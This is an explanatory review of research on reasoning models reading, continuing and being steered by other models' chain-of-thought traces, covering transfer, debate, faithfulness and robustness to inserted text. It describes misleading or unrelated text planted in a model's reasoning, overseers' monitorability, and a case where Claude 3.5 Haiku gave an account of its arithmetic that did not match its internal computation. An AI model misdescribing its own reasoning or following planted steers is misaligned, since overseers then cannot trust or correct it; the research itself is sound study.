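# Letting AI models read and build on each other's reasoning: gains and safety trade-offs

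## What it means for one model to share its reasoning with another

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its thinking at length before it answers. This written thinking is called its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Because a trace is ordinary text, another model can use it. The second model can answer from the trace, continue it from the middle, or have a piece of it inserted partway through its own reasoning. Researchers have tested all three arrangements, mostly since 2025.

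### Why a model can continue text it did not write

Language models work on tokens, short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. A model writes one token at a time. It computes a probability for every token that could follow the text so far, the software running it picks one, and the slightly longer text becomes the input for the next step. For a trace $X$ of $K$ tokens, written in response to a problem $I$, Hsu, Buffelli and colleagues (2025), in *Group Think*, express this as a product, which written out term by term is

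$$P(X \mid I) = P(x_1 \mid I) \times P(x_2 \mid I, x_1) \times \cdots \times P(x_K \mid I, x_1, \ldots, x_{K-1})$$

Here $x_1$ is the first token, $x_2$ the second and so on, and each $P$ is a probability that the model computes from its weights, the numbers set by training. The probability of the whole trace is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on all the tokens before it. The expression has no term for who wrote the earlier tokens. If an experimenter replaces half of one model's trace with half of another's, the first model still computes the probability of the next token in the same way.

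The same holds for how computers run these models. To avoid repeating work, the software keeps a key-value cache, a store of internal representations of earlier tokens that the model uses to generate the next one. *DéjàVu* (2024), a paper on serving language models, describes how the model first processes the whole prompt and fills the cache, then adds an entry for each new token it generates. Pasted-in reasoning enters the cache with the rest of the prompt.

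A model may benefit from reading another model's reasoning. A model can do only a limited amount of sequential computation for each token. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that writing down intermediate results gets around this limit, because the model can base later steps on what it has already written and take as many steps as the problem needs. Another model's intermediate results could serve the same purpose. But developers train most reasoning models to work alone, as Li and Goyal (2025) point out in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, and another model's text may look quite unlike anything the receiving model would have written. Experiments are needed to find out whether the receiving model continues such text well.

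### Forms of sharing

A word problem from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) can illustrate the main forms of shared reasoning. A chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. How many gems are there? A full trace has three steps: 175 − 35 = 140 rubies; 2 × 140 = 280 emeralds; 175 + 140 + 280 = 595 gems.

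The simplest thing to pass on is the finished trace. One model, the provider, writes all three steps. Another, the receiver, gets the problem with those steps in place of its own thinking and only has to give the answer. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) did this in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* by putting the provider's text between the markers that open and close the receiver's thinking. A receiver could just copy 595 from the last line, so they first had a separate model remove explicit statements of the answer.

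The receiver may also get only a prefix, the first part of the provider's trace. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) cut each trace into ten segments and gave receivers longer and longer prefixes. They either closed the thinking section, so that the receiver had to answer at once, or left it open, so that it could keep reasoning. In the gem problem, the prefix might be only the line that gives 140 rubies, and a receiver that had to answer at once would have to do the remaining two steps without writing them down. *Reasoning Relay* (2025) studied the open-ended case in mathematics and found that a model can often continue a partial trace from a stronger or equal model of the same family.

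In a third arrangement, someone inserts text into the receiver's reasoning after it has begun. Suppose the receiver has written the line about 140 rubies, and someone then adds "so there are 280 emeralds" or a line about an unrelated problem. The inserted text is a steer. The receiver then continues from a trace it only partly wrote, which Li and Goyal call off-trajectory reasoning.

Several attempts at a problem can also run in parallel and exchange summaries. In *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025), each attempt pauses at regular intervals to summarize its progress in at most 256 tokens, and a routing rule determines which attempts receive which summaries. If one attempt is using 210 rubies because of a misreading, it may receive a summary that uses 140 while there is still time to check the number.

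The closest form of sharing has no messages at all. In the Group Think method of Hsu and colleagues, one model runs several threads of reasoning at once over a common key-value cache. Each thread's next token depends on the problem and on everything all $N$ threads have written so far:

$$x_{k+1}^{(n)} = \mathrm{Think}_k^{(n)}\left(I, X_k^{(1)}, \ldots, X_k^{(N)}\right)$$

One thread can start on the emeralds as soon as another has written "140", even mid-sentence. When models take turns instead, each waits for the previous one to finish, which adds latency, the time until the answer arrives. Four threads running together may do more total computation than one and still finish sooner. The cache holds one model's internal representations, so sharing it suits copies of that model, while plain text can go to any model.

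### The proposal for a shared line of reasoning

Li and Goyal observe that reasoning models already work with text they did not write. When a model uses tools, its thinking is interleaved with search results, retrieved documents and program output. They ask whether several reasoners could then work directly on one trace, and give three reasons for wanting this.

Sharing reasoning could make solving a problem more efficient. A large model could do the difficult derivations and leave routine steps, such as checking arithmetic, to a small model that costs less to run. Sharing could also widen exploration, because models or people with different expertise could try more approaches to a problem and combine their skills when it crosses fields.

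The remaining reason is safety. Today, an overseer, human or machine, who sees a trace heading somewhere dangerous can stop the model. On a shared trace, the overseer could instead insert a correction and let the work continue in a safer direction. Overseers might do this earlier and more often than they would stop a model, because a false alarm would only add an unneeded sentence and leave the rest of the work intact.

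For the safety benefit to hold, the receiving model has to act on text that an overseer inserts but reject mistaken or hostile text, which arrives by the same route. Li and Goyal tested 15 models on versions of both abilities, with discouraging results, but the tests concerned right and wrong answers in mathematics and programming. Li and Goyal did not test whether a model would reject an unsafe contribution, and they leave that question to later work.

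### Voting and debate

Using several lines of reasoning on one problem predates reasoning models. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had a model solve the same problem many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and took the most common final answer. If five attempts at the gem problem end in 595, 225, 595, 560 and 595, the vote returns 595. The method relies on correct attempts reaching the same answer while wrong ones go wrong in different ways. With 40 attempts per problem, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. The model makes each attempt without access to the others, and the vote uses only the final answer from each trace.

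In debate, copies of a model can read each other's attempts, but only once those attempts are complete. Du and colleagues had copies answer independently, then showed each copy the others' answers and explanations and asked for an updated response, over several rounds. On the gem problem, one copy resorted to guessing and got 225, while the other got 595. After reading both solutions, the first copy accepted that there were 140 rubies but mistakenly subtracted 35 from the emeralds, for a total of 560. It reached 595 in the next round. With three copies and two rounds, debate scored 81.8% on arithmetic with six two-digit numbers, compared with 69.0% for a majority vote and 67.0% for a single copy. On grade-school problems, its lead over voting was smaller, at 85.0% to 81.0%.

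Later results for debate have been less favourable. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared debate with voting, using five copies of a model on seven benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, voting averaged 76.9% and the best form of debate 73.8%; voting also did better with a second small model. They also proved that in an idealised debate among identical copies, the expected belief in the correct answer stays the same from round to round, even as individual opinions change. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, note that this proof depends on symmetry among the copies. A competing analysis by Hu and colleagues shows that debate can beat voting when at least one opening response clearly points to the right answer. Debate therefore seems to help only under particular conditions, so Yoa and colleagues have one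 lead model consult others only when its confidence is low.

Sharing a trace differs from debate in when the reasoning is passed on and how it is labelled. Du and colleagues' debate prompts attribute the other solutions to "other agents", so the model has a cue to weigh them as someone else's. A transferred prefix or a steer appears in the receiver's own thinking, often with no such cue.

### Useful, correct and faithful

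A reasoning trace can be useful, correct or faithful, and these properties are easy to confuse. A trace is useful if it helps another model reach the right answer, and faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer.

Usefulness can be measured most directly. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) give a weaker model longer and longer prefixes of a trace and record how often it answers correctly, which they call transfer utility. For correctness, Nwadike and colleagues require each step to follow the rules of its subject and to be consistent with the other steps and the conclusion. Faithfulness is harder to establish because it concerns what happened inside the model. Nwadike and colleagues suggest altering a step that ought to matter and checking whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the trace is weak evidence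 of how the model reached its answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a faithful trace needs to record only the internal computations that made a difference.

An explanation can be correct and useful without being faithful to how the model got its answer. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues examined the internal computations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and near 60. When asked how it had got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. That isn't what Haiku did, but anyone who follows the description will get 95, and a weaker model could well learn from it.

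A trace can also be wrong but faithful. Suppose a model misreads the gem problem as "35 more rubies", writes down 210, uses that figure throughout and ends at 805. Its trace is wrong from the first line, but it may accurately show how the model reached its answer. That would make it more useful than an unfaithful trace for finding the mistake.

A correct answer does not show that the written reasoning is correct or complete. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that finds the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12. It writes that the hypotenuse is 16, then uses the true value, 13, without writing down the correction, and gives the correct perimeter of 30. A second model that received the reasoning only up to the 16, and trusted it, would get 33.

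In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) measured how often models give correct answers with faulty reasoning traces. They used artificial word problems so that a program could check every step, and trained small models only on valid traces. On problems like those in training, correct answers and valid traces nearly always occurred together. On the hardest problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6% of the correct answers had invalid traces. More than half of those traces passed every check of form and arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities. In another run, the researchers scrambled the tokens in a tenth of the sentences in the training traces. The resulting model never produced a valid trace, yet it answered 60.1% of the hardest problems correctly, compared with 58.0% for the model trained on the unscrambled traces.

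These models have 124 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and the experiments measure validity, not faithfulness. Still, there is some reason to expect a similar gap in large reasoning models. Puduppully and colleagues observe that prominent published training methods reward the final answer and give little or no direct attention to whether the steps are valid.

Correct reasoning can also be of little use to other models. Roytburg and colleagues compared the transfer utility of 12 models, scoring only traces that had led to right answers, and the most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, came second to last. A trace can also influence the model that reads it even when the trace is wrong. Pal and colleagues found that models given the same trace agree more often, on wrong answers as well as right ones.

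Which of the three properties matters depends on the purpose. A scheme to save computation can use unfaithful traces as long as they help. An overseer who hopes to redirect a model by editing its trace needs the written reasoning to affect what the model does next. The overseer also needs to be able to detect problems in that reasoning, a property known as monitorability.

### Who can read a trace

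Access to traces depends on the developer. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, whose weights are published, and read and edit its full trace. For most closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service, the developer hides the full trace. Roytburg and colleagues left GPT-5, Claude-4.5-Sonnet and Gemini-3-Flash out of their comparison because those services return only summaries of the reasoning. A summary may describe roughly what the model did, but it isn't the text the model was building on. The experiments by Cheng, Pal, and Li and Goyal also use traces from open-weight models.

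## Handing one model's reasoning to another to answer from or continue

Cheng and colleagues tried to find out how much a second model benefits from a trace, and why. They used seven open-weight reasoning models, all small by current standards, in twelve provider-receiver pairs. The three providers were GPT-OSS-20B and two versions of Qwen3-4B. The four receivers were weaker models: Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-1.7B, SmolLM3-3B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The number before the B is the parameter count in billions.

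The problems came from three benchmarks. AIME is an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions with up to ten options, and many of the questions require subject knowledge. ZebraLogic has puzzles in which the solver uses clues to fill in a grid showing who lives in each house and what their attributes are, and an answer counts only if every cell is right.

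Each provider wrote one trace per problem, and the receivers worked from ten prefixes of it, the last being the whole trace. In one mode, a receiver had to answer immediately after a cue such as "Based on the reasoning so far, the final answer is". In the other, it could continue reasoning before answering. The researchers ran each receiver five times on every prefix and took the most common answer.

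### Complete traces and the answers inside them

On their own, the receivers solved between 15.6% and 45.6% of the AIME problems, and the providers between 70.0% and 84.4%. Receivers given complete traces nearly matched the providers. Averaged over all pairs and both modes, their accuracy differed from the provider's by 0.17 percentage points on AIME, 0.46 on MMLU-Pro and 3.63 on ZebraLogic, where some of the shortfall came from answers in the wrong format.

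This doesn't show that the receivers could follow the reasoning, since they may have copied the final answer from the trace. Pal and colleagues removed explicit answers, but Cheng and colleagues left the traces intact and checked for answer leakage by finding the earliest prefix that contained the correct final answer. They then compared that prefix with the earliest one from which each receiver answered correctly.

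On AIME, when receivers first got a problem right depended on whether they could keep reasoning. In one problem, the provider first wrote the correct answer 70% of the way through its trace. Receivers that had to answer at once got the problem right only from that point on, while several that could keep reasoning got it right earlier. Across all cases in which the provider was right and the receiver eventually was too, 94.5% of first successes came at or after the correct answer's first appearance in the trace when receivers had to answer at once, while 88.11% came before it when they could keep reasoning.

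The receivers' accuracy also suggests that they copy when they must answer at once. Working alone, Qwen3-1.7B solves three times as many AIME problems as Qwen3-0.6B. But when given the same prefix and no room to reason, all four receivers did about equally well. Their accuracy depended on what the provider had written so far and hardly on their own ability.

Both AIME percentages are approximate. A program detected leakage by searching the trace for the correct number, which can also appear by chance as an intermediate value. Such chance matches would place leakage too early, inflating the 94.5% and lowering the 88.11%. Problems that a receiver could already solve alone would raise the 88.11%, and the researchers do not report excluding them.

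Leakage explains less on the other benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, 64.4% of first successes in the answer-at-once mode came before the provider had stated the answer. The receivers' own knowledge probably accounts for much of this early success, because they differed in accuracy before seeing any of the trace and kept roughly the same order through much of it. It is therefore also hard to attribute a correct MMLU-Pro answer to the prefix when the receiver reasons further before answering.

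ZebraLogic requires a finer measure, because a trace can fill in most of the grid long before it gives the whole solution. When receivers that answered immediately first succeeded, the partial trace contained 82.8% of the correct cells on average. Receivers that kept reasoning needed only 37.7% and worked out the rest.

### What helps before the answer appears

To see what kind of text helps, Cheng and colleagues took AIME cases in which the receiver failed without a prefix but succeeded when it continued from one that did not yet contain the answer. A language model classified the 494 prefixes. In 235, the provider had mainly set up an approach, and in 234 it had already derived something concrete. The other 25 were mixed or unclear. The labels are rough, as the researchers agreed with 42 of the 50 they checked by hand.

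One of the approach-level prefixes was about a game in which players remove one or four tokens at a time. It contained the provider's definition of a losing position and a plan to work up from small cases, but no worked cases, so the receiver had to find the pattern itself.

A derivation-level prefix came from a problem that asks for the number of triples of non-negative whole numbers $a, b, c$ that add up to 300 and satisfy a second, more complicated equation. The provider had reduced the second equation to

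$$100(ab + bc + ca) - abc = 2{,}000{,}000$$

From here, a solver can notice that, because the numbers add up to 300, this equation is the same as $(100-a)(100-b)(100-c) = 0$. At least one number must therefore be 100, and counting the possibilities gives 601. The prefix saves the receiver some algebra but does not include the factorization that finishes the problem.

A trace may also carry information specific to the model that wrote it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) tested this by having a judge model predict other models' answers with and without a chain of thought to read. Reading a Llama model's reasoning improved the judge's exact predictions of that model's answers by 24.0 points, and of other models' answers by 18.2 points on average. Most of the information that helped the judge seems to have been about the problem, and a smaller part about the model that wrote the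 reasoning.

### Stopping the provider when receivers agree

If receivers can often finish from part of a trace, the provider doesn't need to write the rest, but it is hard to know when to stop it without knowing the right answer. Cheng and colleagues propose stopping when receivers agree. After each new segment, two to four receivers answer from the prefix written so far. A one-step rule stops the provider as soon as they all give the same answer, while a two-step rule waits until they give the same answer on two prefixes in a row. If they never agree, they answer from the complete trace.

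The rules performed as follows with four receivers. Changes in accuracy are in percentage points relative to the provider working alone, and "trace used" is the share of the provider's reasoning written before the stop.

| Benchmark and rule | Answer at once: accuracy | Answer at once: trace used | Keep reasoning: accuracy | Keep reasoning: trace used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, one-step | −11.93 | 67.83% | −3.33 | 59.53% |
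| AIME, two-step | +1.51 | 81.56% | −0.74 | 73.67% |
| MMLU-Pro, one-step | −7.48 | 52.04% | −1.95 | 53.35% |
| MMLU-Pro, two-step | −2.76 | 67.29% | −0.73 | 55.86% |
| ZebraLogic, one-step | −3.75 | 85.57% | −0.21 | 81.49% |
| ZebraLogic, two-step | −0.56 | 93.87% | +0.28 | 89.18% |

Smaller groups stop earlier and make more mistakes. With two receivers answering at once under the one-step rule, AIME accuracy fell by 26.95 points.

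At least one of the paper's MMLU-Pro figures for receivers that keep reasoning must be wrong. With two receivers, the paper lists 57.41% of the trace used under the one-step rule and 40.84% under the two-step rule, but a rule that waits for a second agreement cannot stop earlier than one that needs only the first.

On AIME, the two-step rule works largely because two-step agreement usually comes after the provider has written down the answer (leakage). With four receivers, this was true of 91.67% of two-step agreements, compared with 66.89% of one-step agreements. Much of the saving must therefore come from cutting text the provider would have written after reaching its answer. Receivers can also agree on a wrong answer, since they share a trace and can repeat its mistakes.

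The "trace used" columns don't count the receivers' computation. If a provider would write 10,000 tokens on an AIME problem, and four receivers that keep reasoning satisfy the two-step rule at the seventh prefix, which is close to the average in the table, the provider saves 3,000 tokens. But by then each receiver has run five times on each of seven prefixes, for a total of 4 × 7 × 5 = 140 continuations. At 500 tokens each, probably a low guess for competition mathematics, the receivers have written 70,000 tokens. The scheme then saves money only if a receiver's token costs less than about one twenty-third as much as a provider's. Running each receiver once per prefix would cut the total to 14,000 tokens and raise the threshold to about one fifth, but without the majority vote, accuracy might fall below the reported figures.

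Answering immediately takes much less compute because each receiver writes only a few tokens. If the provider stops at the eighth prefix, it avoids writing 2,000 tokens, while the four receivers together read 32,000. Models read a prompt faster than they write, so this could be worthwhile with a very large provider. It probably wouldn't be with the models in the study, because two of the three providers have 4 billion parameters, while the four receivers have about 13 billion in total.

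Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the rule shifts computation to the receivers. They simulated it on traces the providers had already finished. They present agreement as a useful signal for stopping and do not claim to have built a working system. They also did not measure how long a user would wait if the provider had to pause for the receivers after every segment.

### Whose traces are easiest to use

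Three providers are too few to show what makes a trace easy for another model to use. The transfer-utility comparison by Roytburg and colleagues covers 12, with 84,396 traces on competition mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science (GPQA) and logic puzzles from law school admissions tests (LSAT). Their main receivers were Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-1B. Neither had specific training to write out reasoning, and each could add up to 1,024 tokens to a prefix before answering. The researchers scored a provider $T$ by averaging the receivers' accuracy over the length of its traces:

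$$\mathrm{FOTU}(T) = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \mu_T(x)$$

FOTU stands for first-order transfer utility, $X$ is a set of positions along the trace (2%, 4% and so on up to 100%), and $\mu_T(x)$ is the receivers' accuracy when they have the first $x$ percent of the trace. A provider scores higher the earlier its traces become useful, so one whose traces help only in the last few lines scores badly even if receivers always get the answer in the end.

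Kimi-K2-Thinking, a large Chinese model, ranked first in transfer utility. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B ranked second, although it was only eighth in accuracy. Across models and benchmarks, transfer utility had a weak negative correlation with accuracy (−0.39) and a fairly strong positive correlation with trace length (0.68). GPT-OSS-120B, which was accurate but ranked second to last in transfer utility, averaged 581 tokens on MATH, while Kimi-K2-Thinking averaged 2,164. Short traces may omit steps that a strong model can do without writing them down but a weak model can't.

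Leakage could distort this ranking too, because a provider that states its answer early will look helpful. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the comparison using only prefixes in which they had detected no answer. The overall ranking changed little, with a correlation of 0.81 between old and new. But Kimi-K2-Thinking dropped from first to sixth on MATH and from second to ninth on GPQA, so much of its lead on those two sets came from stating answers early. GPT-OSS-120B came last on both sets, which means leakage does not explain its low rank.

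The ranking was also similar with stronger receivers, including Llama-3.3-70B, though model family made some difference. When the receiver was Qwen2.5-14B, providers built on Qwen models rose an average of two places on MATH. A trace may be easier to continue when it resembles what the receiver would have written. *Beyond the Answer* (2026), a paper on distillation (training one model on text produced by another), similarly distinguishes a trace's content from how accessible it is to a particular student. A student can find a valid derivation hard to learn from, and a trace with familiar wording can contain a wrong step.

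For oversight, it matters whether a weak model can also check the traces it can continue. Roytburg and colleagues asked small models to judge whether traces were correct. On MATH, when a provider had higher transfer utility, a larger share of its traces flagged as wrong really were wrong. For Phi-3-Mini, the correlation was 0.90 when another model had planted the errors and 0.87 when the errors were natural. On GPQA, the relationship disappeared once the researchers controlled for length. The small models judged those traces at close to chance, probably because they lacked the scientific knowledge to check them.

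### Training models to write traces that others can finish

Rewarding a model for correct final answers does not directly train it to write steps that another model can use. In *Beyond Correctness*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) added a reward for such steps. While training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they cut each of its solutions at a random point between 30% and 90% of its length and had Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct finish it. The larger model was rewarded when the smaller one reached the right answer, and this reward had ten times the weight of the reward for the larger model's own correct answer.

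On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the model trained this way reached 77.0% accuracy, compared with 76.2% for one trained on its own answers alone. Majority voting over 64 attempts raised these figures to 84.2% and 82.2%. With Llama-3.1-8B, majority voting improved from 59.8% to 63.4%, but the accuracy of single attempts fell from 50.0% to 45.0%.

Lee and colleagues found that the receiver's success rate dropped in the later stages of ordinary training on correct answers, even while the trained model's own accuracy held steady. This fits the low ranking of GPT-OSS-120B, but the drop doesn't always happen. Pal and colleagues trained two small models on medical calculations, rewarding correct answers, and then passed their traces to five other models. The 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's own accuracy rose from 11% to 18%, while the accuracy of the models that received its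 traces stayed at about 30%. Llama-3.2-3B's own accuracy rose from 12% to 45%, and its receivers' accuracy rose from 25% to 44%.

### When a handover makes the receiver worse

In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, longer prefixes generally led to better answers. Earlier tests with models not trained as reasoning models show that a handover can also lower accuracy. In *Reasoning Relay*, Llama-3.1-8B solved 47.76% of MATH problems alone, but 42.18% when it had to continue solutions that were started by Llama-3.1-70B, a stronger model of the same family, and cut off early. It did better than it had alone only when the solutions were cut at the latest of three points, solving 50.06%.

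The paper attributes failed handovers partly to differences between model families, but its results don't fit that explanation well. At the latest cut, the same receiver reached 63.80% with prefixes from Gemma-3-4B, which belongs to another family. Gemma-3-4B's higher accuracy as a provider in these tests (68.06%, against 60.80% for the large Llama model) may have mattered more than its family.

In Cheng and colleagues' study, the providers all outscored their receivers, so the results cannot show what happens when the weaker model writes the trace. Pal and colleagues provide some evidence from 100 medical calculation questions. GPT-OSS-20B answered 43% correctly with its own reasoning, 45% with an empty trace, and only 24% with a trace from a 1.5-billion-parameter Nvidia model.

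Training the weaker model for the task may change this. *Allspark* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had a weak and a strong model take turns extending one trace, with the strong model giving the final answer. The weak model was trained alongside a frozen copy of itself and rewarded when the copy reached the right answer. It therefore learned to write text that helps a partner, without practising with the strong model.

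In a small test, Qwen3-4B alone solved 96.9% of mathematics questions and 81.2% of logical reasoning questions. With an untrained Qwen3-1.7B as partner, these scores fell to 93.0% and 79.7%. When the partner had ordinary training to solve problems by itself, the mathematics score fell further, to 89.8%, and the reasoning score was almost unchanged at 79.6%. With the specially trained partner, the scores were 96.1% and 82.8%. Each set had only 128 questions, with one attempt at each, so the gain in reasoning over Qwen3-4B alone is about two questions.

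The larger test used Inkling-Small, a model with 276 billion parameters, as the trained partner on 96 abstract visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The larger Inkling model, with 975 billion parameters, improved from 78.1% to 81.6% when each setup ran at its best setting. The same partner also helped models from other families that were not used in its training. Kimi K2.6 gained 11.5 points, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra gained 17.7 points in its medium thinking mode and 5.2 in its full thinking mode.

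Some of the gains with Kimi and Nemotron may have come from the test procedure. In the paired runs, the software closed the reasoning and asked for an answer even if the models had reached their token limit, while a model working alone had to finish by itself. Liang and colleagues therefore describe this as a comparison of complete procedures. Running the strong model alone with the same request for an answer would show how much the partner's reasoning contributes.

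## Whether a model can use a hint or resist a distraction placed in its reasoning

A model that takes over another's reasoning may do badly because it fails to build on good reasoning or because it fails to abandon bad reasoning. Overall accuracy doesn't separate the two, so Li and Goyal designed a test for each. Recoverability is how often a model still solves a problem after a distraction is placed in its reasoning. Guidability is how often a model can use a correct partial trace from a stronger model to solve a problem it could not solve alone. They tested 15 open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on 1,507 mathematics problems, and 14 of them on 1,762 programming problems.

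### How the tests work

Both tests put a steer into the model's thinking and have the model continue from there:

$$(r^{\text{off}}, a^{\text{off}}) \sim M\left(\,\cdot \mid q, [r^{\text{og}}, r^{\text{steer}}]\right)$$

Here $M$ is the model, $q$ is the problem, $r^{\text{og}}$ is the model's own reasoning so far and $r^{\text{steer}}$ is the inserted text. The model writes the rest of the trace, $r^{\text{off}}$, and an answer, $a^{\text{off}}$. Only the answer counts towards the score.

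The recoverability test uses problems that the model can solve alone. For the main mathematics results, Li and Goyal chose 200 problems that all 15 models had solved eight times out of eight, so a wrong answer almost certainly comes from the distraction. They kept the first 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the model's own trace, cutting at the end of a sentence. On a new line they added "Wait. Let me think", followed by the first 20% of the same model's reasoning about a different problem. In the gem problem, the trace might reach 140 rubies and then turn to the area of a triangle. The model recovers if it returns to the gems and answers 595. Because the distraction is about another problem, a model that continues with it will get the wrong answer, and nobody has to check the distraction for errors.

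The guidability test uses problems that the model solves at most once in eight attempts. The steer is the first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of a trace from a stronger model (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B or QwQ-32B). It goes at the start of the thinking because the model's own earlier reasoning might already contain a mistake. The five strongest models left too few unsolved mathematics problems to test, so the guidability results cover ten models in mathematics and seven in programming.

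### Recovering from a distraction

Average recoverability was 74.9% in mathematics and 59.1% in programming. The models differed widely, as this selection from the mathematics results shows. All figures are percentages, and "opening kept" refers to a follow-up test described below.

| Model | Accuracy alone | Recoverability, all positions | Distraction at the start | At the start, opening kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
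| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9 | 98.4 | 97.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.1 | 85.9 | 71.0 | 95.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.0 | 71.8 | 32.5 | 75.0 |
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 47.5 | 60.6 | 44.0 | 89.0 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 72.3 | 69.8 | 21.0 | 74.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 80.5 | 79.7 | 53.0 | 64.5 |
| LIMO-32B | 67.3 | 29.3 | 18.0 | 58.0 |
| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6 | 33.4 | 16.5 | 55.0 |
| Average of all 15 | 67.4 | 74.9 | 55.9 | 84.5 |

AM-Thinking-32B was the most accurate model on its own but the second worst at recovering. Li and Goyal conclude that models with better benchmark scores are often more fragile. In mathematics, that pattern comes largely from AM-Thinking-32B and LIMO-32B. The other four models in the top group average 81.3% on recovery, not far below the 84.3% for the six least accurate models. The evidence is stronger in programming, where the six most accurate models average 50.9% and the other eight average 65.2%.

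Distractions did the most damage at the start of a trace, where average recoverability was 55.9%, compared with 76.7% when the model had already written a fifth of its trace. This is surprising because models do little problem-solving in their opening lines and mostly restate the question. Li and Goyal suspected that the restatement itself helps a model recover. When they repeated the test with the first paragraph of the model's own trace kept before the distraction, average recoverability at the start position rose to 84.5%, even though the restatement gave the models no information that wasn't already in the prompt.

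Keeping the opening also changed the results at later positions, which is harder to explain because a trace cut at 20% or later should normally include its opening anyway. R1-Qwen-1.5B improved by 28 points at the 20% position, and Qwen3-30B-A3B fell from 95.5% to 66.0% at the 80% position. The two sets of runs may have differed in some other way, so the start position provides the clearest evidence that restating the question helps.

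Which model had written the distraction made little difference. When Li and Goyal took distractions from five other models, 14 of the 15 scores moved by less than five points. Doubling the length of the distraction lowered average recoverability over the same positions modestly, from 51.4% to 47.5%, on problems sampled separately for each model, including some that the model often fails unaided.

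### Other distractions, and plausible mistakes

Earlier experiments had also found poor recovery. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, placed unrelated reasoning at the start of a model's thinking. When asked directly whether such reasoning addressed the question, the larger models nearly always answered correctly, but they often followed it when it appeared in their own thinking. With only the first tenth of an unrelated trace inserted, the smallest model in the main series (7 billion parameters) scored 1.3 times as high as the largest (70 billion). Yang and colleagues read 30 of the largest model's failures and found that in 28 it had continued the unrelated reasoning, often stopping to check its work on the wrong problem.

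By contrast, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, found near-perfect recovery in most cases. They tested nine open-weight models by replacing one step of a correct trace, for example with the start of a discussion about biased training data. Several features of their test make recovery easier or raise the score. The distraction was one step long, whereas Li and Goyal used a fifth of a trace. The earliest cut came about 10% of the way in, which usually leaves the restated question in place. They also sampled eight continuations per problem and counted the problem as a success if at least five were right. A model that recovers in 80% of individual attempts on every problem would pass this majority test on about 94% of problems.

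Recovery took extra computation. In seven of the nine models, an unrelated step made the rest of the trace 21% to 74% longer than in the original run. On logic problems, adding "Wait" after an early unrelated step raised majority recovery by 20.5 points. Li and Goyal placed a similar phrase before the distraction, which may have hindered recovery by making the change of subject look like the model's own decision.

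Accuracy depended on the style of the reasoning as well as its content. Von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the trace so far. The paraphrase kept the meaning but contained fewer expressions of doubt, and accuracy fell more consistently than with any other change. A provider that writes confidently could therefore make a receiver less likely to check its work, even if the provider's reasoning is sound.

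Inserting an unrelated problem is also a poor test of how a model handles the mistakes a collaborator is likely to make. The model has to recognise that the text is about something else, but it doesn't have to find an error in a calculation. In *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 rewrite a short part of a correct trace to be coherent but misleading. Qwen3-8B then solved only 14.7% of a set of grade-school problems that it had solved in all four earlier attempts. The same model recovered from Li and Goyal's unrelated text 85.9% of the time, on harder problems.

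Some plausible mistakes do less damage, since the models in von Recum and colleagues' study usually recovered from a single wrong step too. Larger size may also help models more with mistakes of this kind. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) found in *Fragile Thoughts* that arithmetic errors reduced small models' accuracy by 50–60% but did much less harm to large ones.

### Building on a hint

Guidability was low in mathematics. On problems that none of the ten models could reliably solve, scores ranged from 3.0% for R1-Qwen-1.5B to 9.2% for R1-Qwen-32B, averaged over the four hint lengths. Even with 80% of a stronger model's trace, no model scored above 14.2%.

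Scores were higher, ranging from 19.7% to 35.0% with an average of 26.7%, when Li and Goyal selected the unsolved problems separately for each model. However, 18.6% of the steers already contained the correct answer. Some of the other successes may not have depended on the hint, because eight attempts give only a rough estimate of ability. A problem that a model solves one time in five has about an even chance of being selected as unsolved.

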